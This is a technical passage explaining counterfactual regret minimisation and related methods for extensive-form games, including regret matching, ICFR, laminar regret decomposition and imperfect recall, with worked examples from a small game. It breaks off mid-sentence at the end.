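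For the four rounds, the recursion gives $F(J) = 3$ and $F(I) = \max(2+3,\; 3+0) = 5$, which equals the external regret. The theorem gives 6 because it adds the gain from playing $b$ at $I$ to the gain from playing $c$ at $J$, although no single plan achieves both.

The sum has to ignore negative regrets. Suppose $b$ yields 2.5 and the history consists of $(ac,\text{L})$ and $(ad,\text{R})$. Player 1 earned 5, and $b$ would also have earned 5, so external regret is 0. At $J$ player 1 guessed right both times, so the local regret is $3-5=-2$. At $I$ it is 0. Including the negative term would give a sum of $-2$, which is below the external regret, because the plan $b$ never visits $J$ and so loses nothing there.

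Farina (2021), in *Regret circuits and the Counterfactual Regret Minimization (CFR) paradigm*, derives the same bound from two rules for combining learners. The first rule adds the regrets of decisions in separate branches. The second covers a choice between branches, where the combined regret is at most the regret of the choice itself plus the largest regret among the branches. In the small game this gives $3 + \max(0,3) = 6$. When several branches of a choice contain further decisions, the second rule counts only the largest of their regrets, so applying it directly can give a tighter bound than the sum over all information sets.

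### Regret matching

The theorem turns one large learning problem into many small ones. Zinkevich and colleagues solve each small problem with regret matching, a rule based on a 1956 theorem by David Blackwell. At each information set, the player keeps a running total $r(I,a)$ for each action. In the next round, the player chooses each action with probability proportional to its total, treating negative totals as zero. If no total is positive, the player chooses uniformly at random.

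Suppose player 1 adopts this rule after the four rounds. The totals at $J$ are 3 for $c$ and 1 for $d$, so player 1 plays $c$ with probability $3/4$. At $I$ the totals are 2 for $a$ and 3 for $b$, so player 1 plays $a$ with probability $2/5$. If player 2 picks L in round 5, $c$ is worth 3, $d$ is worth 0, and the mixture at $J$ is worth 2.25. The totals at $J$ become $3 + 0.75 = 3.75$ and $1 - 2.25 = -1.25$, so player 1 plays only $c$ there until the totals change again. At $I$, $a$ is worth 2.25, $b$ is worth 1, and the mixture is worth $0.4 \cdot 2.25 + 0.6 \cdot 1 = 1.5$. The totals become 2.75 for $a$ and 2.5 for $b$. Action $a$ now has the larger total because play at $J$ has improved.

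Each round takes two passes through the player's decisions. The first goes down the tree and multiplies the local probabilities into a realisation plan, and the second goes back up and computes the counterfactual values. Farina points out that any other regret minimiser for a single choice can replace regret matching.

Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the player's highest and lowest payoffs, $n$ the number of the player's information sets, and $A$ the largest number of actions at any of them. Regret matching keeps each local regret below $\Delta\sqrt{A}\,\sqrt{T}$, so the theorem gives

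$$R_i^T \le \Delta\, n\, \sqrt{A}\, \sqrt{T}.$$

In the small game this is $3 \cdot 2 \cdot \sqrt2 \cdot \sqrt T$, or about $8.5\sqrt T$, which guarantees an average regret of at most 0.01 after 720,000 rounds against any opponent. In practice, average regret often falls much faster than such worst-case bounds guarantee.

In a two-player zero-sum game, if both players' average regrets are below $\epsilon$, their average strategies form an approximate Nash equilibrium in which neither player can gain more than $2\epsilon$ by deviating. Counterfactual regret leaves out the player's own probability of reaching $J$, but the average strategy must weight each round's choice at $J$ by that probability. In the four rounds, player 1's plan reached $J$ three times and played $c$ in two of them, so the average strategy plays $c$ with probability $2/3$. Averaging the realisation plans gives the same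 result, since $x(J,c)=1/2$ and $x(I,a)=3/4$, and $(1/2)/(3/4)=2/3$. Including the choice at $J$ from round 4, when the plan did not reach $J$, would incorrectly give $3/4$.

Zinkevich and colleagues ran the method on a simplified version of two-player limit Texas Hold'em with $1.65 \times 10^{12}$ game states, about a hundred times more than earlier methods could handle. They sampled the cards in each iteration, so an iteration touched only 18,496 states. After two billion iterations, which took less than 14 days on four processors, a perfect opponent within the simplified game could win only 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand from the resulting strategy, compared with 750 thousandths from a player who always folds. They also proved that, for poker, the bound on regret does not depend on how finely the simplified game distinguishes the cards, because the probabilities of the different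 hands add up to one.

### Two differences from the regret of a sequence

The counterfactual regret at $J$ is 3, while the regrets of $(J,c)$ and $(J,d)$ are 4 and 3. The measures differ in which rounds they include and in whether they sort those rounds by the action the player chose. The table shows the effect of each difference separately.

| Rounds included | All that player 2 allows | Only those where player 1's plan reaches $J$ |
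|---|---|---|
| Whatever player 1 chose at $J$ | 3 | 4 |
| Only those with $c$ at $J$ | 1 | 4 |
| Only those with $d$ at $J$ | 3 | 3 |

The counterfactual regret is at the top left, and the regrets of the two sequences are at the bottom right. Dropping round 4 raises the top entry from 3 to 4, because the good choice that player 1 planned at $J$ in that round no longer offsets the earlier mistakes.

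Counterfactual regret is based on what a single action would have earned if player 1 had chosen it every time. The regret of $(J,c)$ instead measures only the gain from replacing $c$, so rounds in which player 1 chose $d$ do not affect it. CFR with regret matching therefore does not in general keep the regrets of sequences low, and *Hindsight and Sequential Rationality of Correlated Play* (Morrill, Sarfati and colleagues, 2020) gives a game where it fails to do so.

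### A decision that costs nothing

If the player's plans never reach $J$, the regrets of $J$'s sequences are zero, no matter how bad the choices at $J$ are. The regret of an earlier sequence often reflects the mistake instead. For example, if player 1 uses $bd$ in every round and player 2 always picks L, the regret of $(I,b)$ grows by 2 per round, because its alternatives include going to $J$ and playing $c$.

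This safeguard fails when $J$ is not worth visiting even with the best choice there. Suppose $b$ yields 4 instead of 1, and the players again use $(bd,\text{L})$ in every round. No plan earns more than 4, so player 1's external, internal and swap regrets are all zero, as is the regret of every sequence. If player 2 has no reason to deviate either, $(bd,\text{L})$ is a Nash equilibrium. But player 1's plan is to choose $d$ at $J$, which earns 0 against L while $c$ earns 3, so the counterfactual regret at $J$ grows by 3 in every round.

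Naming $d$ instead of $c$ at $J$ doesn't lower player 1's payoff as long as player 1 always plays $b$. But if player 1 plays $a$ by mistake once in a hundred rounds, it lowers the average payoff by 0.03 per round. And if the payoff of $b$ later falls, player 1 has learned nothing about how to play at $J$. Both $bc$ and $bd$ are best responses to L, but only $bc$ is what *Reduced Space and Faster Convergence in Imperfect-Information Games via Regret-Based Pruning* (2016) calls a counterfactual best response, a strategy that maximises counterfactual value even at information sets its own earlier actions avoid.

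### Rationality at every reachable decision

Game theorists usually deal with such cases by requiring sequential rationality, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982. A player must choose optimally at every information set, given beliefs about which of its nodes play has reached. Bayes' rule determines these beliefs wherever the opponents' strategies could lead to the information set. Elsewhere, applying the rule would mean dividing by zero, and refinements of Nash equilibrium differ in how they assign beliefs.

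Morrill and colleagues' condition, observable sequential rationality, requires that no alternative they consider gains counterfactual value from any information set onwards. For fixed alternative plans, this means that $F^T(I)$, the regret over everything from $I$ onwards, must not be positive at any $I$. The history with $(bd,\text{L})$ in every round fails this test at $J$, although it passes every test based on payoffs from the start of the game.

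Unmodified CFR meets the condition in the long run. The proof of the theorem bounds $F^T(I)$ by the local regrets at and below $I$, which CFR keeps low, so the guarantee holds at the same rate as the one for external regret. It also covers games that have more than two players or are not zero-sum. However, CFR does not by itself protect against the trigger deviations used to define a sequence's regret. Morrill and colleagues describe learning rules that meet the condition and also protect against trigger deviations in their later paper on efficient deviation types.

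Zhang (2022), in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Converging to Forgiving Correlated Equilibria*, changes the equilibrium concept itself. In an extensive-form correlated equilibrium as defined above, a player who disobeys gets no more advice. Zhang's mediator keeps advising, and the advice must be worth following even for a player who has ignored earlier advice. He compares this to a navigation app that works out a new route after a wrong turn.

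The equilibrium inequality no longer requires that the player's recommended moves lead to the information set, only that the player could get there if they tried. It must hold separately for each history of advice. At $J$ there are four histories, one for each combination of $a$ or $b$ with $c$ or $d$. If $b$ has a payoff of 4 and the mediator always draws $(bd,\text{L})$, a player at $J$ who was advised to play $b$ and then $d$ gains 3 by playing $c$, so the mediator's distribution is not a forgiving correlated equilibrium.

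Separating the histories also prevents the cancellation in the four-round example. The advice $a$ followed by $c$ occurs in rounds 1 and 2, where switching to $d$ gains 4. The advice $b$ followed by $c$ occurs in round 4, where switching gains nothing, and round 4 no longer offsets rounds 1 and 2. Zhang's condition is therefore stricter than both the usual equilibrium inequality and the pooled counterfactual test. The drawback is that the number of histories doubles with each earlier two-way decision, so an information set that follows ten such decisions has 2,048.

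### When the opponents keep play away

Counterfactual regret still misses mistakes at information sets that the *opponents'* plans rule out, because every continuation value there is 0. For example, suppose player 1 holds a market that player 2 may enter. If player 2 stays out, player 1 earns 2 and player 2 earns 0. If player 2 enters, player 1 can either share the market, so that each earns 1, or fight, so that player 1 earns 0 and player 2 earns −1. Suppose that in every round player 1 plans to fight and player 2 stays out.

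Player 2 has no regret, since entering would have lost 1. Player 1 has no regret of any kind, since the plan to fight was never used. But the threat is not credible, because fighting would lower player 1's payoff once player 2 had entered. The foolish choice had no effect on the outcome in the game with $b$ worth 4, but here it keeps player 2 out of the market.

Morrill and colleagues accept this limit on the grounds that a review of past play provides no information about a position that never arose. That is a reasonable view of a player's own record, but it is less satisfactory as a description of equilibrium, since player 2's decision to stay out depends entirely on what player 1 would do in that position.

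PBE-CFR, the learning rule in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, drops the weighting by the opponents' reach. It computes the value of an action as if play had already reached the information set, using a belief about which node play is at. In the market game the information set has a single node, so the belief puts probability 1 on that node, and planning to fight produces a regret of 1 in every round.

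PBE-CFR must update the beliefs after every round. At information sets that the current strategies reach, it uses Bayes' rule. At the others, it ranks the nodes by plausibility and spreads the belief evenly over the most plausible ones. A node loses plausibility if reaching it requires a move that a player currently never makes. Spreading the belief evenly can discard information. Suppose player 1 currently never plays $a$ in the small game, and player 2 plans L with probability 0.3. Both nodes at $J$ are equally plausible, so each gets belief 1/2, which makes $c$ worth 1.5 and $d$ worth 1. Counterfactual regret would use player 2's actual mixture, against which $c$ is worth 0.9 and $d$ is worth 1.4.

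The convergence proof covers only two-player zero-sum games, so it does not apply to the market game. Running times were typically longer than for ordinary CFR but of the same order of magnitude. In tests on about 2,000 games that are not zero-sum, with payoffs of around 10, the largest gain from changing any single action averaged about 0.01 after 500 rounds. After 5,000 rounds, this gain was 30% lower in one group of games and 15% lower in the other. If it had shrunk like $1/\sqrt T$, it would have fallen by 68%. The solutions are good approximations, but these results do not show that the gain goes to zero in games that are not zero-sum.

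Selten's older remedy is to assume that players make mistakes. If every action must have a probability of at least $\epsilon$, play can reach every information set and every choice affects the expected payoff. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, player 2 enters the market in at least one round in a hundred on average, so planning to fight lowers player 1's payoff by about 0.01 per round. But a position that takes three mistakes to reach may have a weight of only one in a million. Ren, Sun and colleagues (2025) explain that a large $\epsilon$ distorts the equilibrium, while a small one slows learning at rarely reached positions. Their paper, *Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium*, presents an algorithm, again for two-player zero-sum games, that adjusts $\epsilon$ during learning and provably converges in the limit.

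### Constant local regret

The bound for regret matching grows like $\sqrt T$ at every information set. Sullins and Kash prove that, for a variant called IR-PRM+, every local regret stays below a constant that depends on the game but not on the number of rounds. They use this result to bound external regret.

Like regret matching, the variant keeps running totals, but it resets any negative total to zero after each round. Before each round it predicts that the payoffs will be the same as last time and adds this prediction to the totals. It then shifts all the totals by the same amount so that the length of the vector they form does not change. After the round it corrects for the prediction error. The length never decreases, and the local regret never exceeds it. As the vector grows longer, the same feedback moves the strategy less, so the players' predictions about each other improve and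 the lengths stop growing. This argument applies only when all the players use the rule, whereas the bound for regret matching holds against any opponent.

It also needs a condition on the game. Let $F_I(x)$ be the vector of counterfactual values of the actions at $I$ when the players use the strategies $x$. There must be fixed strategies $x^*$ and positive weights $w_I$ such that

$$\sum_I w_I \,\langle F_I(x),\, x^*_I - x_I \rangle \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } x,$$

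where the sum runs over the information sets of both players. In words, switching to $x^*$ at one information set at a time must be worth at least nothing in total, whatever the players are currently doing. In two-player zero-sum games, a Nash equilibrium satisfies the inequality if $w_I$ is the probability that the player's own equilibrium moves lead to $I$.

The original small game, played as a zero-sum game, meets the condition. In equilibrium player 1 plays $a$ and then $c$ with probability 0.4, and player 2 plays L with probability 0.4. All three weights are 1. If player 1 currently plays $a$ with probability $p$, the sum is $0.2(1-p)$ whatever the players do afterwards, so it is never negative.

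If $b$ has a payoff of 4, player 1 never plays $a$ in equilibrium, so the weight of $J$ is 0 and the theorem does not apply. Sullins and Kash leave open whether a weaker condition would be enough.

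## Bounding the regret one information set at a time

The regret of a sequence compares actual play with the best of all alternative plans, and the number of alternatives grows exponentially with the number of decisions that follow. If an action leads to 20 information sets with two choices each, the player can continue in more than a million ways. Counterfactual regret minimisation handles this by giving every information set its own small learner. Celli and colleagues prove that the regret of a sequence splits into smaller regrets in much the same way. The difficulty is that several of these smaller regrets then belong to the same information set, where the player makes only one choice per round.

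### Finding the best alternative from the bottom up

Fix a sequence $\sigma = (I,a)$ and keep only the rounds it triggers, those with $m_\sigma^t = 1$. For an information set $K$ at or below $I$, let $B_K$ be the most that one fixed way of playing on from $K$ would have earned in these rounds:

$$B_K = \max_{\hat\pi_i} \sum_{t=1}^T m_\sigma^t\, V_K^t(\hat\pi_i) = \max_{a' \in A(K)} \Bigl[\, \sum_{t=1}^T m_\sigma^t\, u_i^t[K,a'] + \sum_{K' \in C(K,a')} B_{K'} \Bigr].$$

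This is the same dynamic programming that gave the regret of $(I,a)$ earlier. We can maximize separately at each information set $K'$ where the player may act next, because under perfect recall the choices in separate branches do not restrict each other. *Hierarchical Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2023) uses the same fact in its proof for a variant of CFR. Information sets below different children cannot coincide because they begin with different histories.

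For the action with 20 information sets below it, the recursion needs 20 comparisons and then one more at $I$.

### Subtree regret and local regret

A learning rule has to select which decision to improve after each round, not just find the best alternative at the end, so we have to divide the regret itself among the information sets. Celli and colleagues do this with two definitions, both for a fixed trigger $\sigma = (I,a)$ and an information set $K$ at or below $I$.

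The subtree regret covers everything from $K$ onwards:

$$R_{\sigma,K}^T = \max_{\hat\pi_i \in \Pi_i(K)} \sum_{t=1}^T m_\sigma^t \bigl( V_K^t(\hat\pi_i) - V_K^t(\pi_i^t) \bigr).$$

When $K = I$, this is the regret of the sequence, $R_\sigma^T$. The trigger stays the same as $K$ moves down the tree, so the same rounds count at every $K$.

The local regret covers only the single action at $K$. Let

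$$\hat u_K^t(a') = u_i^t[K,a'] + \sum_{K' \in C(K,a')} V_{K'}^t(\pi_i^t)$$

be the value of taking $a'$ at $K$ and then following the plan that the player used in round $t$. The total gain from always taking $a'$ at $K$ is

$$r_{\sigma,K}^T(a') = \sum_{t=1}^T m_\sigma^t \bigl( \hat u_K^t(a') - \hat u_K^t(\pi_i^t(K)) \bigr),$$

and the local regret $\hat R_{\sigma,K}^T$ is the largest of these gains. Celli and colleagues call it "laminar subtree regret". If we dropped the indicator $m_\sigma^t$ and counted every round, it would be the immediate counterfactual regret at $K$.

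The small game has six local regrets. Action $b$ at $I$ has value 1 in every round, while action $a$ at $I$ has the value of the plan's choice at $J$, which is 0, 0, 0 and 3 in the four rounds.

| Trigger | Rounds | Gains at $I$ | Local regret at $I$ | Gains at $J$ | Local regret at $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(I,a)$ | 1, 2, 3 | $a$: 0, $b$: 3 | 3 | $c$: 3, $d$: 4 | 4 |
| $(I,b)$ | 4 | $a$: 2, $b$: 0 | 2 | $c$: 0, $d$: −3 | 0 |
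| $(J,c)$ | 1, 2 | | | $c$: 0, $d$: 4 | 4 |
| $(J,d)$ | 3 | | | $c$: 3, $d$: 0 | 3 |

The trigger $(I,b)$ has a local regret at $J$ because going to $J$ is one of the alternatives to $b$. This holds even though a plan that starts with $b$ never reaches $J$. If player 1's plan in round 4 had been $bd$ instead of $bc$, the gain from playing $a$ instead of $b$ would have been $0-1=-1$, so the local regret at $I$ would have been 0. The local regret at $J$ would have been 3. The regret of $(I,b)$ would still have been 2, but the mistake would have appeared at $J$ instead of $I$.

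### The exact decomposition

Lemma 1 of Celli and colleagues connects the two kinds of regret:

$$R_{\sigma,K}^T = \max_{a' \in A(K)} \Bigl[\, r_{\sigma,K}^T(a') + \sum_{K' \in C(K,a')} R_{\sigma,K'}^T \Bigr].$$

This is the recursion for $F^T(I)$ from the proof for CFR, restricted to the rounds that trigger $\sigma$, and its proof makes the same two changes to actual play. Replacing only the action at $K$ by $a'$ gains $r_{\sigma,K}^T(a')$. Then replacing the choices below $a'$ gains at most the subtree regret at each $K'$ in $C(K,a')$, with equality for the best replacements.

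For the trigger $(I,a)$, the subtree regret at $J$ equals the local regret there, 4, because $J$ is player 1's last decision. At $I$, Lemma 1 gives $\max(0+4,\; 3+0) = 4$, which is the regret of $(I,a)$. For $(I,b)$, it gives $\max(2+0,\; 0) = 2$.

Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2018) introduced this idea as laminar regret decomposition in *Online Convex Optimization for Sequential Decision Processes and Extensive-Form Games*. They decompose external regret, but in a wider setting, where the player's probabilities at a decision point may come from any convex set, such as one that gives every action a minimum probability, and the loss there may be any convex function of those probabilities. With ordinary probabilities and linear losses, the decomposition gives a new proof that CFR works. The proof holds for any selection of rounds, provided the same rounds count at every information set. Celli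 and colleagues use this to select the rounds that trigger $\sigma$.

### The bound from local regrets

Lemma 1 still contains subtree regrets. Lemma 2 removes them, at the price of turning the equality into a bound:

$$R_{\sigma,K}^T \;\le\; \max_{\hat\pi_i \in \Pi_i(K)} \; \sum_{K' \text{ at or below } K} \mathbb{1}[\hat\pi_i \in \Pi_i(K')]\; \hat R_{\sigma,K'}^T.$$

For each plan that leads to $K$, we add up the local regrets at $K$ and at every information set below it that the plan's own moves allow the player to reach, then take the largest total.

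The proof starts from Lemma 1. The maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the separate maxima, so

$$R_{\sigma,K}^T \le \hat R_{\sigma,K}^T + \max_{a' \in A(K)} \sum_{K' \in C(K,a')} R_{\sigma,K'}^T.$$

We can bound each $R_{\sigma,K'}^T$ on the right in the same way and continue until we reach the player's last decisions, where subtree regret and local regret are equal. At each step we pick one action at one information set, and together these actions form a plan. The local regrets we collect are those at the information sets the plan leads to.

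For $(I,a)$, the local regrets at $I$ and $J$ both count for a plan that starts with $a$, and they add up to $3 + 4 = 7$. Only the 3 at $I$ counts for a plan that starts with $b$, so the bound is 7, although the regret is 4. The 3 at $I$ is the gain from switching to $b$, and the 4 at $J$ is the gain from going there and playing $d$, so no single plan can achieve both. *Composability of Regret Minimizers* (Farina, Kroer and Sandholm, 2018) shows, through its rules for combining learners, that this slack can enter only where a player chooses between branches.

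Lemma 2 is tighter than the theorem of Zinkevich and colleagues in one respect. That theorem has to leave out negative local regrets, but Lemma 2 can include them because it sums only over the information sets on one plan's route. In the earlier two-round history with a payoff of 2.5 for $b$, the local regrets for $(I,a)$ are 0 at $I$ and $-2$ at $J$. The total is $-2$ for a plan that goes to $J$ and 0 for a plan with $b$, so the bound is 0, which equals the regret.

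If every local regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, Lemma 2 implies that the regret of every sequence does too. Since that regret determines the equilibrium gap, the players can make the gap small by all keeping their local regrets low.

### An algorithm with several learners per information set

At $J$ in the small game, four local regrets depend on the same choice. A rule such as regret matching keeps one set of running totals, so it can't track all four. But they don't all change in the same round. If the plan is $ac$, the choice at $J$ affects the regrets for $(I,a)$ and $(J,c)$. Under $ad$, it affects those for $(I,a)$ and $(J,d)$, and under a plan that starts with $b$, it affects only the one for $(I,b)$.

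Celli and colleagues build their algorithm, internal counterfactual regret minimisation (ICFR), on this observation. Every information set $K$ has one learner that minimises internal regret, and one external-regret learner for each sequence that leaves the path to $K$ at an earlier information set. The small game therefore has three learners: an internal one at each of $I$ and $J$, and an external one at $J$ for the sequence $(I,b)$.

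Each round has the following steps:

1. The player builds a plan from the top of the tree downwards. If the actions chosen so far lead to $K$, the internal learner at $K$ supplies the action there.
2. If they do not lead to $K$, the player finds the place where the plan left the path to $K$, and the external learner for that sequence supplies the action. If the plan names wrong turns at several information sets above $K$, only the first counts, because the plan never reaches the others.
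3. After the round, the player computes $\hat u_K^t$ at every information set from the opponents' plans and passes it to the learner that chose the action there. The other learners at $K$ receive nothing.

The internal learner at $J$ handles the regrets for $(J,c)$ and $(J,d)$ at once, because the local regret for $(J,c)$ is the gain from replacing $c$ in the rounds when the plan reached $J$ and chose $c$. In their experiments, Celli and colleagues use a method by Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour as the internal learner. It keeps one external learner for each action, which proposes what to play in place of that action. It then chooses action probabilities that stay the same when each action is replaced according to its learner's proposal. If the learner for $c$ always proposed $d$ and the learner for $d$ always proposed $c$, each action would have probability 1/2.

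The third step is easy to get wrong. In the pseudo-code of one preprint version, Celli and colleagues update the external learners at $K$ in the rounds in which the plan leads to $K$, which are the rounds in which the player doesn't use them. The proof requires updating them in the rounds in which the plan does not lead to $K$, and the version in the conference proceedings has this correct condition.

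In the small game, suppose player 2 picks R whenever player 1's plan starts with $a$ and L whenever it starts with $b$. Under the preprint's condition, the external learner at $J$ receives payoffs only from rounds with $a$, so it settles on $d$, which pays 2 against R. It then also supplies $d$ in the rounds with $b$, where $c$ would earn 3. At $I$, action $a$ is therefore worth 2 in the rounds with $a$ and 0 in the rounds with $b$, while $b$ is always worth 1. The internal learner at $I$ has no regret, yet the regret of $(I,b)$ grows by 2 in every round with $b$, because $ac$ would have earned 3. Under the correct condition, the external learner receives payoffs from the rounds with $b$ and settles on $c$. Action $a$ is then worth 3 in those rounds, so the learner at $I$ moves away from $b$.

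### Why the regrets stay low

Two kinds of local regret at $J$ now have a learner of their own, but the one for $(I,a)$ does not. Lemma 3 of Celli and colleagues covers it. Let $I$ be an information set at or above $K$, and let $\sigma(I)$ be the player's sequence leading to $I$. Then

$$\hat R_{\sigma(I),K}^T \;\le\; \sum_{a \in A(I)} \hat R_{(I,a),K}^T,$$

so if every regret on the right grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the regret on the left does as well.

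Under perfect recall, a plan contains the sequence $\sigma(I)$ exactly when it leads to $I$. Each such plan picks one action at $I$, so the rounds counted on the left side divide into one group per action. The left side uses the same replacement at $K$ in every group, while the right side may use a different one in each, so the right side is at least as large. In the example, $\sigma(J)$ is $(I,a)$, and the local regret for $(I,a)$ at $J$ is 4, which is less than the sum $4+3=7$ of the regrets for $(J,c)$ and $(J,d)$.

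The convergence proof sorts the local regrets at an information set $K$ into three groups by their trigger:

- **Triggers at $K$ itself.** These regrets change only when the plan leads to $K$, and the internal learner then chooses the action. Its low internal regret keeps all of them low.
- **Triggers above $K$ that lead away from it.** In any round, at most one of these regrets changes. It belongs to the sequence with which the plan left the path, and the external learner for that sequence chose the action.
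- **Triggers above $K$ that lead towards it.** Lemma 3 bounds each of these by the regrets for triggers at the next information set on the path. Those triggers belong to one of the other two groups or again lead towards $K$, in which case the lemma applies once more.

Suppose, for example, that a player has three successive decisions $I_1$, $I_2$ and $I_3$, where action $a$ at $I_1$ and $I_2$ leads to the next decision and $b$ ends the player's decisions. At $I_3$, the regret for $(I_1,a)$ is at most the sum of the regrets for $(I_2,a)$ and $(I_2,b)$. An external learner bounds the regret for $(I_2,b)$. The regret for $(I_2,a)$ is at most the sum of the regrets for the actions at $I_3$, and the internal learner bounds those regrets.

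All local regrets therefore grow more slowly than the number of rounds. Celli and colleagues conclude that if all players use ICFR, the equilibrium gap of the empirical frequency of play tends to zero with probability 1.

The proof does not address how the payoffs at $I$ in the small game can depend on the action the learner draws there. This step needs more care because the standard guarantees for regret minimisers assume that a round's payoffs do not depend on that round's draw. The value of $a$ is whatever the choice at $J$ earns. The internal learner makes that choice if the draw at $I$ was $a$, and the external learner makes it if the draw was $b$. The longer 2021 article by Farina and colleagues uses a different construction.

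### How many regrets there are

A player has at most one local regret for each pair of a sequence and an information set. In three-player Leduc poker, the largest poker game in the experiments, each player has 3,294 information sets and 7,687 sequences, and so at most about 25 million local regrets. Every information set offers at least two actions, so the number of plans has more than 990 digits.

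The actual number of local regrets is far smaller than 25 million because a trigger counts only at its own information set and below. In this version of Leduc, each of the two betting rounds allows at most two raises, so a player acts at most three times per round and six times per game, choosing among at most three actions each time. An information set therefore has at most 18 triggers, and a player has at most 59,292 local regrets. In Kuhn poker, player 1 has 18 local regrets, six for each card, compared with 64 plans.

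Each round updates one learner per information set, so the work per round depends on the size of the game tree, not the number of plans.

### The experiments of 2020

Celli and colleagues tested ICFR on seven versions of four games. The games were Kuhn poker; Leduc, in which players get one private card and later see one shared card; Goofspiel, in which they bid cards for prizes and learn the others' bids only at the end; and Battleship on a 2×2 grid with one ship per player.

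| Game | Players | Information sets per player | Sequences per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, 3 cards | 3 | 12 | 25 |
| Kuhn, 4 cards | 3 | 16 | 33 |
| Goofspiel, 3 ranks | 2 | 213 | 262 |
| Goofspiel, 4 ranks | 2 | 8,716 | 10,649 |
| Goofspiel, 3 ranks | 3 | 837 | 934 |
| Leduc, 3 ranks | 3 | 3,294 | 7,687 |
| Battleship | 2 | 1,413 and 1,873 | 2,965 and 4,101 |

Celli and colleagues ran each game for up to 10,000 rounds with 50 random seeds. The equilibrium gap fell roughly like $1/T$, so ten times as many rounds made it about ten times smaller. At the $1/\sqrt T$ rate typical of worst-case bounds, it would have become only about three times smaller. The faster rate was observed in these games but has not been proved. Battleship was noticeably harder, and they suspect that equilibria that mix many joint plans take longer to learn.

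They also compared running times, but for a weaker kind of equilibrium, the normal-form coarse correlated equilibrium, which corresponds to low external regret. On three-player Leduc, with more than 9,000 information sets in total, ICFR brought the largest possible gain from deviating down to 0.1 in about nine hours on a 64-core machine. That gain is small, since a player can lose up to 13 chips in this game. Earlier algorithms had not reached 0.1 within 24 hours on a smaller Leduc game, with 1,200 information sets and one bet per round. Because the two games differ, the comparison gives no exact speed-up.

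*Faster No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated and Coarse Correlated Equilibria* (2022) also builds one regret minimiser for each trigger sequence and then combines them.

### The role of perfect recall

Both the decomposition and Lemma 3 depend on perfect recall, which Farina, Kroer and Sandholm build into their framework by assuming that a player's decision points form a tree.

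Suppose a player with no opponent chooses $a$ or $b$ at $I$, forgets the choice, and then chooses $c$ or $d$ at $K$. The payoffs are as follows.

| | $c$ | $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1 | −2 |
| $b$ | 0 | 2 |

Suppose the player uses $ac$ in every round. Switching only to $b$ lowers the payoff from 1 to 0, and switching only to $d$ lowers it to −2. Counterfactual value ignores the player's own probability of reaching a node, so it counts both nodes at $K$, but $c$ still has the higher value, with $1+0=1$ against $-2+2=0$ for $d$. Neither information set has positive counterfactual regret, yet $bd$ would have earned 2, so external regret grows by 1 per round and the sum of the local regrets no longer bounds it. Working from the bottom up also fails, because $c$ is better after $a$ and $d$ is better after $b$, but the player has to make the same choice in both cases. The regret of a sequence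 is also ambiguous here, since $(K,c)$ could mean "$a$, then $c$" or "$b$, then $c$".

Researchers still want to use games with imperfect recall because forgetting makes a game smaller. Poker programs had been running CFR on such games with good results before anyone could explain why it worked. Lanctot, Gibson and colleagues (2012), in *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall*, gave the first regret bounds for this case. They start from a game with perfect recall and merge some of its information sets. They call the result well-formed if the end positions below any two merged information sets can be paired up so that

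- the payoffs of each pair are the same up to a constant factor,
- so are the chance probabilities,
- the opponents cannot tell the paired positions apart, and
- the player cannot tell them apart later on either.

Merged information sets then have proportional positive regrets for each action. After the merger, CFR has access only to the sum of these regrets, but lowering the sum lowers each of them. So the player's average external regret in the original game falls like $1/\sqrt T$, as it does under perfect recall.

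One example is a poker game with two private dice, one rolled before each of two betting rounds. After the second roll, a player who remembers only the sum cannot distinguish a 1 then a 5 from a 4 then a 2, but this makes no difference to the rest of the game. Forgetting the individual rolls cuts the memory that CFR needs by 67%.

If the payoffs match only up to a margin, the bound has an extra term that does not shrink with the number of rounds. Lanctot and colleagues also tested games that their theory doesn't cover. In phantom tic-tac-toe, where players do not see each other's moves, letting players forget the order of their own successful moves reduced memory use by 87%. Average regret in the full game was only slightly higher, though it no longer went to zero. In the dice game Bluff, remembering only the last eight bids reduced memory use by 85%, with a very small increase in regret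 after millions of iterations.

These results do not extend to every game. Lanctot and colleagues construct a zero-sum game that satisfies all the conditions except that the opponent can tell the merged positions apart. From the third round on, CFR plays the same strategies in this game, although player 1 could earn more with a different fixed strategy, so average regret stays constant.

Kroer and Sandholm (2014), in *Imperfect-Recall Abstractions with Bounds in Games*, also loosen the condition on chance, so that the probabilities of paired positions may differ by some error. Their bounds hold whichever algorithm solves the smaller game. The part that comes from mismatched payoffs grows with the number of decisions a player makes along one path instead of the total number of information sets, which can make it exponentially smaller. They attribute the difficulty of imperfect recall to players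 being able to influence which node of their own information set they are at, as they do in the example above by choosing $a$ or $b$.

Without such conditions on the game, even the single-player problem is NP-hard. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, describe it as maximising a polynomial in the player's action probabilities. Because it is so hard to solve, they look for strategies that the player cannot improve by changing only one decision. The plan $ac$ in the example is such a strategy, even though it earns only half as much as $bd$.

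They find that CFR does not apply in this general setting, but regret matching can still search for these strategies. At each information set, it uses the rate at which the expected payoff changes with the probability of each action. Unlike counterfactual value, this rate includes the player's own probability of reaching the information set. On 61 test problems, a variant called RM+ converged within the time and iteration limits in 90% of cases, compared with 72% for projected gradient descent, the standard method. RM+ found the highest payoff of any method tested in 70.5% of the problems, compared with 44% for gradient descent. Neither method guarantees the best strategy, and Tewolde and colleagues construct a problem in which the payoffs of both end up arbitrarily far below the best possible.

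## Minimising the regret through linear maps of realisation plans

The convergence proof for ICFR leaves one step unproved, because the payoffs that a learner receives at an information set can depend on the action it has just drawn there. Farina and colleagues avoid this by having the learner choose deviations, such as "when the plan calls for $a$ at $I$, continue with $\hat\pi_i$", instead of actions. A short calculation then turns the learner's choice into a strategy for the player. The method is efficient because every such deviation is a linear map on realisation plans.

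### Changes of course as matrices

Fix a trigger $\sigma = (I,a)$ and a plan $\hat\pi_i$ that leads to $I$. For a sequence $\tau$ that ends at $I$ or below it, let $y(\tau)$ be 1 if $\hat\pi_i$ contains $\tau$, and 0 otherwise. For every other sequence, let $y(\tau)=0$. The change of course turns a realisation plan $x$ into $x'$, where

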